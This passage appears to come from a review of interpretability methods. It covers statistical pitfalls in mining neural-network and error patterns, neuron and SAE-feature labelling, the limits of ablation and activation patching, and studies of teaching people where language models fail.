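JANUS did worst on LongBench v2 because the test had few decoys per property, with 100 decoys for 41 properties. Each decoy counts as 0.41 of a property, so a single property can pass only if its difference is larger than every decoy's. When no property has a real difference, the largest of the 141 differences belongs to a property about 29% of the time. This is close to the 23% of shuffles in which JANUS selected something before the holdout check. Increasing the decoys to 1,000 cut the rate of false reports after the holdout check from 8.4% to 3.7%.

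Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six properties on the linked tables and likewise none on the benchmarks, and it made fewer false reports. Exact p-values are easy to compute for a fixed list of yes/no properties, so there seems to be little reason to use decoys in that case. Repantis and colleagues don't claim that JANUS is better.

The low power in the last column matters more for interpreting the benchmark results. JANUS confirmed a real pattern about 80% of the time only when the difference reached 36–37 points, or 46–47 with the LongBench v2 settings. Large differences between groups of questions may therefore exist even when JANUS confirms no patterns.

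More data would help, but only for differences clearly above the 10-point minimum in step 6. If half of the questions have the property and the error rate without it is 40%, a 15-point difference needs about 276 holdout questions to pass that step 80% of the time, by Repantis and colleagues' approximation. They had 60 to 80. A true difference of exactly 10 points would pass only about half the time, however many questions there were.

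### Minimum support and numerical ranges

Corrections for chance apply to a fixed set of patterns, but the analyst's settings determine which patterns are in it. A high minimum support excludes rare patterns before any test, and Hämäläinen and Webb point out that these can be the most significant ones. Setting a minimum support and confidence also doesn't ensure a positive association. On Covtype, a standard benchmark dataset, the top 197,183,686 rules found this way were all negative, meaning their two sides occurred together less often than expected by chance.

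A mined pattern can arise by chance when its items are nearly always present. Suppose two units are each active on 99 of 100 inputs, and each is off on a different input. Both are active on 98 inputs, so a rule from one to the other has a confidence of 0.99. But independent units with the same activity rates would be active together slightly more often, on 98.01 inputs on average. Filtering by lift would remove the rule.

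Numerical features also require a choice of ranges. Suppose a model is wrong about 40% of 100 people aged 18–25 and 10% of 300 people aged 26–40. With a single range of 18–40, the error rate is 17.5%, and the higher rate among the youngest is easy to miss. Trying many cut-offs and keeping the best one brings back the problem of multiple testing. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%, although overlapping ranges would lower it.

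For the benchmarks, Repantis and colleagues split each numerical property at its median in the discovery set, without looking at the errors, and used the same cut-off on the holdout set. This avoids fitting the cut-off to chance patterns in the errors, but a median split would dilute a problem that affects only the longest tenth of questions. Methods that learn their ranges, such as DiffSub, can find such a group, but they then need new data to test it.

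### Explaining more than the highest activations

The activation threshold determines when a unit is recorded as 1. ExplaiNN counts any positive activation, while methods that name neurons often count only the highest values. Compositional Explanations (2020) takes the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations and searches for a logical formula of concepts, such as "(chair and table) or kitchen", that matches the image regions where those activations occur.

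La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) tested the effect of the activation threshold in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. When they lowered it for 100 neurons of ResNet18, an image classifier, the formulas describing those neurons named colours more often and objects less often. In a doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, La Rosa (2024) warns that comparing networks at one threshold can therefore miss concepts that their neurons respond to at other activation levels.

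Their own method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, sorts each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm. For each range, it searches for the formula of up to three concepts with the greatest overlap:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the formula holds and the activation is in the range}}{\text{area where at least one of these is true}}.$$

One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another had unrelated labels (windmill, closet and amusement park) in different activation ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% to be polysemic across all ranges, compared with 31% in an earlier study of the highest activations alone. Much of the difference could come from checking more labels. If each of five ranges had an independent 31% chance of an unrelated label, 84% of neurons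 would have at least one.

### The same labels in an untrained network

La Rosa and colleagues also ran the method on randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. In every range, the formulas combined colours and very general concepts, such as "black or blue or grey". La Rosa and colleagues call these default labels. In the trained ResNet18, the lowest range nearly always received a default label too.

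| Activations | Average overlap (IoU) | Default labels | Predictions changed by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% only | 0.08 | – | 12.9% |
| Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The least informative labels have the highest overlap scores. Large, common concepts easily overlap with activations that cover much of an image, so a high score doesn't show that a neuron has learned the concept. Default labels may also explain part of the shift towards colours at lower thresholds, since lower thresholds include more weak activations.

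The pattern depends on how close activations are to zero, not on whether they fall in the lowest range. DenseNet161's activations can be negative, so its near-zero values fall in the middle range, where 95% of the labels were defaults.

The last column shows how often the network changed its prediction when La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one range. Masking even the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, so activations without a meaningful label can still affect the output. This supports using a low threshold when mining for units that affect the output, but not when naming them. The ranges contain different numbers of activations, so similar percentages don't mean that all activations matter equally. Masking the top 0.5% changed as many predictions as masking range 2, which probably contains far more activations.

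The number of ranges is also a setting. With more than five ranges, labels often repeated, fewer than 30% were new, and scores fell slightly.

### Checks that a user can run

The simplest check is to repeat the search with different settings. An analyst could halve and double the minimum support, shift the boundaries of numerical ranges, and compare an activation threshold of zero with one that keeps only each unit's top 5% of activations. If a pattern appears at only one setting, the analyst should report that setting with it. Picking the setting that gives the most appealing pattern would be another form of multiple testing.

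Resampling shows how much a pattern depends on particular rows. Repantis and colleagues repeated the division into discovery and holdout sets 200 times. JANUS confirmed the long-chain property every time, but confirmed the combination of a long chain, an indirect question and confusing rows only 132 times. On MuSiQue, it confirmed nothing in 197 of the 200 splits. All the splits reuse the same questions and answers, so they can show that a pattern is unstable but can't replace new data. If two patterns cover almost the same rows, a miner may return one in some samples and the other in the rest, so comparing the rows they cover is a fairer test of stability than looking for exact matches.

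Retraining the model from a different random starting point tests whether a pattern is specific to one network or usually appears when such networks learn the task. The analyst can compare patterns in input features directly. But unit 6 in one network has no particular relation to unit 6 in another, so the analyst has to compare patterns of units by the inputs that activate them or by their redescriptions. A pattern that disappears after retraining may still correctly describe the first network, which is what matters to someone auditing a model already in use.

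## Do the patterns reflect what the model computes, and can people use them?

A pattern that survives the checks for chance and settings can support three claims of increasing strength. The first is that it holds in the data, for example that two units are usually active together. The second is that it predicts the model's output on new inputs. The third is that the model's computation depends on it, so the output would change without it. Mining and holdout data can support the first two claims, but they can't show that the third is true.

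### Two units that always fire together

Suppose a network has two units, *u* and *v*, that are either on (1) or off (0). It predicts "positive" when this score is above zero:

$$\text{score} = 2u + 0v - 1.$$

Both units respond to the same thing, so they are on for the same 40 of 100 inputs. Only *u* affects the score, but a miner gets identical results for both units.

| Itemset | Support | Confidence for "positive" | Lift | WRAcc |
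|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*u*} | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.24 |
| {*v*} | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.24 |
| {*u*, *v*} | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.24 |

More data won't distinguish *u* from *v* as long as their activations match, but an intervention does. Setting *u* to 0 turns all 40 positive predictions negative, while setting *v* to 0 changes none of them.

Removing one unit at a time can also mislead. If the score were 2*u* + 2*v* − 1, both units would feed the output, but either would be enough for a positive prediction. Removing *u* or *v* alone would not change the prediction, and only removing both would show that the network uses them.

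### What interventions establish

Ablation means setting a unit to zero and rerunning the model. ExplaiNN uses a similar test, which sets weights to zero. An ablation needs a control because almost any disturbance changes a network's output a little.

Liu and Deng used a fairly strict control to test SAE features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They removed features whose weights promote a group of similar tokens, and measured how much the score of each feature's most promoted token changed. The control was to remove a feature of matched size that was active at the same position but promoted no such group. The feature that promoted a group had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. They tested each feature on the text that activated it most, so its effect on ordinary text may be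 smaller.

Ablation tests what a unit contributes to later layers, but not what activates it. To test what activates it, an analyst can edit the input. If replacing "coffee" with "tea" switches a unit off, the unit responds to something that differs between the two texts, which could be the drink or the letters. Further edits can narrow this down. Input edits can also show that a feature of the input affects the prediction, but not which units carry the effect. Some edits produce inputs unlike any the model was trained on. For example, a graph network predicted "house" for damaged graphs that contained no house.

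### When an intervention creates an unfamiliar state

Interventions on units have the same weakness. In the two-unit example, setting *v* to 0 while *u* stays at 1 creates a combination that never occurs in the data.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that it is hard to intervene on latent vectors without moving them outside the region that natural inputs produce. One such intervention, activation patching, replaces part of one input's latent vector with the matching part of another's. Suppose the natural vectors for a class fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that some patches will leave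 the natural region unless it is a box aligned with the axes. They also found clear shifts away from natural vectors in three common methods, one of which replaces a layer's vectors with an SAE's reconstructions.

A shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. The danger is that it activates a pathway the model never normally uses. Suppose the two-unit network had an extra term:

$$\text{score} = 2u + 3\,\text{ReLU}(v-2) - 1.$$

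Since *v* is never above 1, this term is always zero on real inputs. But if an analyst sets *v* to 5 on an input where both units are off, the score rises from −1 to 8 and the prediction becomes "positive". The analyst might conclude that *v* normally produces positive predictions, although it never does. According to Grant and colleagues, some published experiments multiplied feature values by as much as 15. An intervention can also cause changes that appear only in contexts the analyst didn't test.

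As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps altered vectors close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the shift without making the interventions less accurate. It reduces harmless shifts as well as harmful ones, and they present it as a first step.

Another option is to flag suspicious interventions. *reward-lens* (2026), a toolkit for analysing models that score AI answers, records the mean μ and covariance Σ of each component's normal activations. It then measures how far an altered activation *a* is from them:

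$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}.$$

By default, the tool flags activations with *D* above 2. This threshold suits a single number but is too low for a long vector. If the tool applies the formula as written to ten normally distributed values, it would flag about 95% of ordinary activations. The tool classifies a flagged change as harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in output. But a change with a small effect on one input may have a larger effect on others, and a large effect may be genuine.

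For patterns of on/off units, a simple check is to count how many rows of the activation matrix contain the combination that an intervention creates. If none do, the result describes the model's behaviour in a state it may never enter.

### When the description is wrong

Even if the model depends on a unit, the unit's description may be wrong because the vocabulary lacks the right concept. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the texts that contain the letters "coff". In a set of 1,000 texts, 95 mention coffee, 5 mention coffins and none mention both. If the vocabulary contains topics but not letter sequences, the best description may be "mentions coffee". Its WRAcc is 0.095 × 0.9 = 0.0855, or 95% of the maximum of 0.09, so the error is hard to detect from the score.

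*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports such a feature in Llama-3.1-8B. The study used published SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. A language model had labelled the features from the texts that activated them. One feature in layer 29 was wrongly labelled "references to coffee", as it was also active on "coffin". Suppressing it had an effect consistent with that activation: the model continued a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin".

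Ronge and colleagues judge a feature's label by two conditions, taken from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. The feature must be active when the concept appears in the input, and changing the feature must change the concept's role in the output. Some features met both conditions, including one in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it made the model name coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink.

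Layer 18 had five features with coffee-related labels. To see whether the labels distinguished them, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to fit each label and measured all five features on all the terms. The table shows rescaled activations.

| Label | Activation on its own terms | Most active feature on those terms |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | Coffee-related experiences (3.38) |
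| Coffee and related terms | 2.02 | Itself |
| Coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | Cafés and coffee culture (1.81) |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | Itself |
| Coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | Coffee and related terms (4.16) |

Only two of the five features were the most active on the terms that matched their own labels. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the labels don't distinguish between the features, although the label about cafés did fairly well. The test may underrate the feature for drinks, which depends on context. It was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison".

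Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but differed in both activation and steering effects. An analyst who merged features with the same label before mining could therefore combine units that do different things. Another feature, supposedly about climate change, was active on 97% of tokens.

Steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature to change the output, was also unpredictable. A small increase in a tennis feature changed the favourite sport the model named from baseball to soccer, and only a larger increase produced tennis. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at a strength of 5 but hot tea at 6 and 8. Strong steering may push the model into unfamiliar states, so these results may not show what the features normally do.

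Ronge and colleagues looked for failures and reported selected examples, so their study doesn't show how common wrong labels are. They also fixed the random seed, so some changes, such as from baseball to soccer, might not recur with another seed. Still, the examples suggest that it's useful to test any redescription on cases that distinguish it from alternatives, such as "coffin" and "cup of poison".

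### Do models have failure patterns worth teaching?

A pattern can be useful without explaining the computation. Knowing where a model tends to fail may be enough for someone deciding whether to trust it. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people descriptions of where a model tends to fail. This improved people's accuracy when they worked with an image model, but not when they answered exam questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model.

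Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. One possibility was that the errors had no pattern, so they grouped questions by existing labels and computed two measures for each group:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{all wrong answers}}, \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{right answers in the group}}.$$

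A group counted as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that at least a third of the answers were wrong. In MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-3.5-turbo reached this threshold in all five maths subjects and in two health subjects, which covered 36.7% of the health errors. In MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems sorted by the skill they require, five skills reached the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo and covered 37.6% of its errors. Only one did for the newer GPT-4o, covering 11.2% of its errors.

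So failure patterns existed, but they differed between models and need updating when a model changes. Unlike lift, the error ratio doesn't compare a group with the rest of the data, so if a model is wrong 40% of the time on everything, every group qualifies. Together, the five maths subjects amount to a warning not to trust this model with university or school maths, rather than a pattern within maths.

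### Can automatic methods find them?

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether four methods could recover these known patterns without seeing the labels. All four use a language model to write the descriptions.

- **Direct** gives the language model all the wrongly answered questions and asks what they share.
- **D5** asks how the wrongly answered questions differ from the correctly answered ones.
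- **IntegrAI**, Mozannar and colleagues' method, clusters latent vectors and refines each description using similar questions outside the cluster.
- **Mapper graphs** link overlapping clusters of latent vectors and merge neighbouring clusters with many errors.

Another language model rated how well the descriptions matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The table shows the average rating of the best matches.

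| Data and model | Known patterns | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS, GPT-4o | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Haiku | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
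| MMLU maths, GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| MMLU health, GPT-3.5-turbo | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Stringham and colleagues consider a score of 4 good enough for teaching, while descriptions that score 3 often omit something important. IntegrAI never scored much above 3, which may help explain why the earlier teaching failed. Adding the model's written reasoning to the questions raised some scores and lowered others.

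Direct did best overall, but its high score on MMLU maths is less impressive than it looks because every subject there counted as a failure pattern. Listing the topics of the wrongly answered questions would therefore score well. Like a search for frequent itemsets, Direct doesn't check whether a description also fits the correctly answered questions. The ratings also don't penalise extra, false descriptions, even though these could mislead users.

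### Do people predict errors better after learning the patterns?

Stringham and colleagues also questioned how the earlier study had measured success, because someone may correctly decide not to trust the model and still answer the question wrong. They therefore measured whether people could tell when to use the model rather than whether people answered correctly.

Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, saw 20 MMLU questions. For each, they chose to use the AI, not use it, or say they were uncertain. They then learned IntegrAI's descriptions from the earlier study and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average gain was large compared with the variation between people (Cohen's *d* = 0.88, *p* = 0.0009). Accuracy rose by 0.20 among people without graduate training in computer science and by 0.11 among the rest.

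The gains varied greatly by subject.

| Subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Questions matching no taught pattern | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Stringham and colleagues think people applied some descriptions too broadly. For example, participants had learned that the model did well on questions "related to sociology" and may have assumed this included moral scenarios. They predicted failure on 16 moral questions before the lesson but on only 3 afterwards. A computer can check exactly whether a case matches an itemset, but a person still has to interpret the words.

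The overall gain is also hard to interpret. For questions that matched no taught pattern, the correct response seems to have been "uncertain", which participants had little reason to choose before the lesson. If five of the 20 questions matched no pattern and counted towards the total, they alone would add about 0.16 to average accuracy, similar to the whole reported gain. The study also had no control group that saw the questions twice without the lesson. It shows that people can learn failure patterns, but not that learning them improves final answers.

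### How the form of a rule affects readers

Moradi and Samwald asked people to rate explanations, but ratings don't show whether people can use the explanations. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested whether people could use invented rules about what aliens like to eat or which medicines they need. The rules were invented so that prior knowledge couldn't help. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the roughly 370 who passed the practice questions. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, check a given one, or decide whether changing one fact would affect whether it was right.

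| Change to the rules | Extra seconds: food / medicine |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Defining concepts separately instead of writing them out in the rules | 7.9 / 13.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 / 1.9 (not significant) |

New concepts slowed people far more than extra lines or repeated terms. This suggests that avoiding unfamiliar vocabulary matters more than avoiding rules that share items, which CIE penalises, though a chemist who already knows what an aromatic amine is may not be slowed by the term. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. Questions about a changed fact were the hardest. They took participants 9 to 21 seconds longer than working out a recommendation and led to more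 mistakes. People would ask such questions after a refusal, for example whether a higher income would have helped.

Short rules are quicker to use, but people don't necessarily find them more convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), online participants judged which of two mined rules was more plausible. Across 1,002 judgments, they preferred longer rules on the datasets about city living standards and poisonous mushrooms, and showed no preference on the other two. Some participants may have misread "and". When the researchers admitted only people who passed questions about its meaning, the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. The questions also excluded many more people, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

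### Confusing support with confidence

In another experiment from the same paper, participants saw each rule's support and confidence. Higher confidence made a rule more plausible to them (a correlation of 0.24), but support had no clear effect (−0.08). One pair of rules predicted that a film had a bad rating. The first was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%, and the second for 29 of 55, or 53%. With only 55 films, the second percentage has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 3 for the first.

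Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, discuss this and other errors that readers of rules may make. They recommend giving counts, such as "80 out of 100", rather than only percentages. They also suggest giving a margin of error, which may be more useful, because people in the film experiment ignored support although they were given counts.

Readers may also reverse a rule, for instance by reading ExplaiNN's rule from huskies to two units as a rule from those units to huskies. People tend to believe statements they have seen before, so a list of overlapping patterns could make a weak finding more convincing as well as harder to read. Kliegr and colleagues base most of these warnings on general psychology and say researchers still need to test them on mined rules.

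It is also uncertain which layout for rules works best. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites a study in which structured text worked better than trees or tables for finding specific conditions, while Lage and colleagues cite another in which people were most accurate with tables. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to the public, people liked rules in plain text but found long ones hard to follow. Some wanted to see only the rules that applied to their case.

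Some participants in *EUCA* also mistook the rules for instructions that people had given the AI. They confused a pattern that predicts the output with one that the computation depends on. Clearer wording might help, such as replacing "If income is low, refuse", which sounds like an instruction, with "the model refused 45 of the 50 applicants with low incomes", which describes only what the model did and shows how many cases support the pattern.
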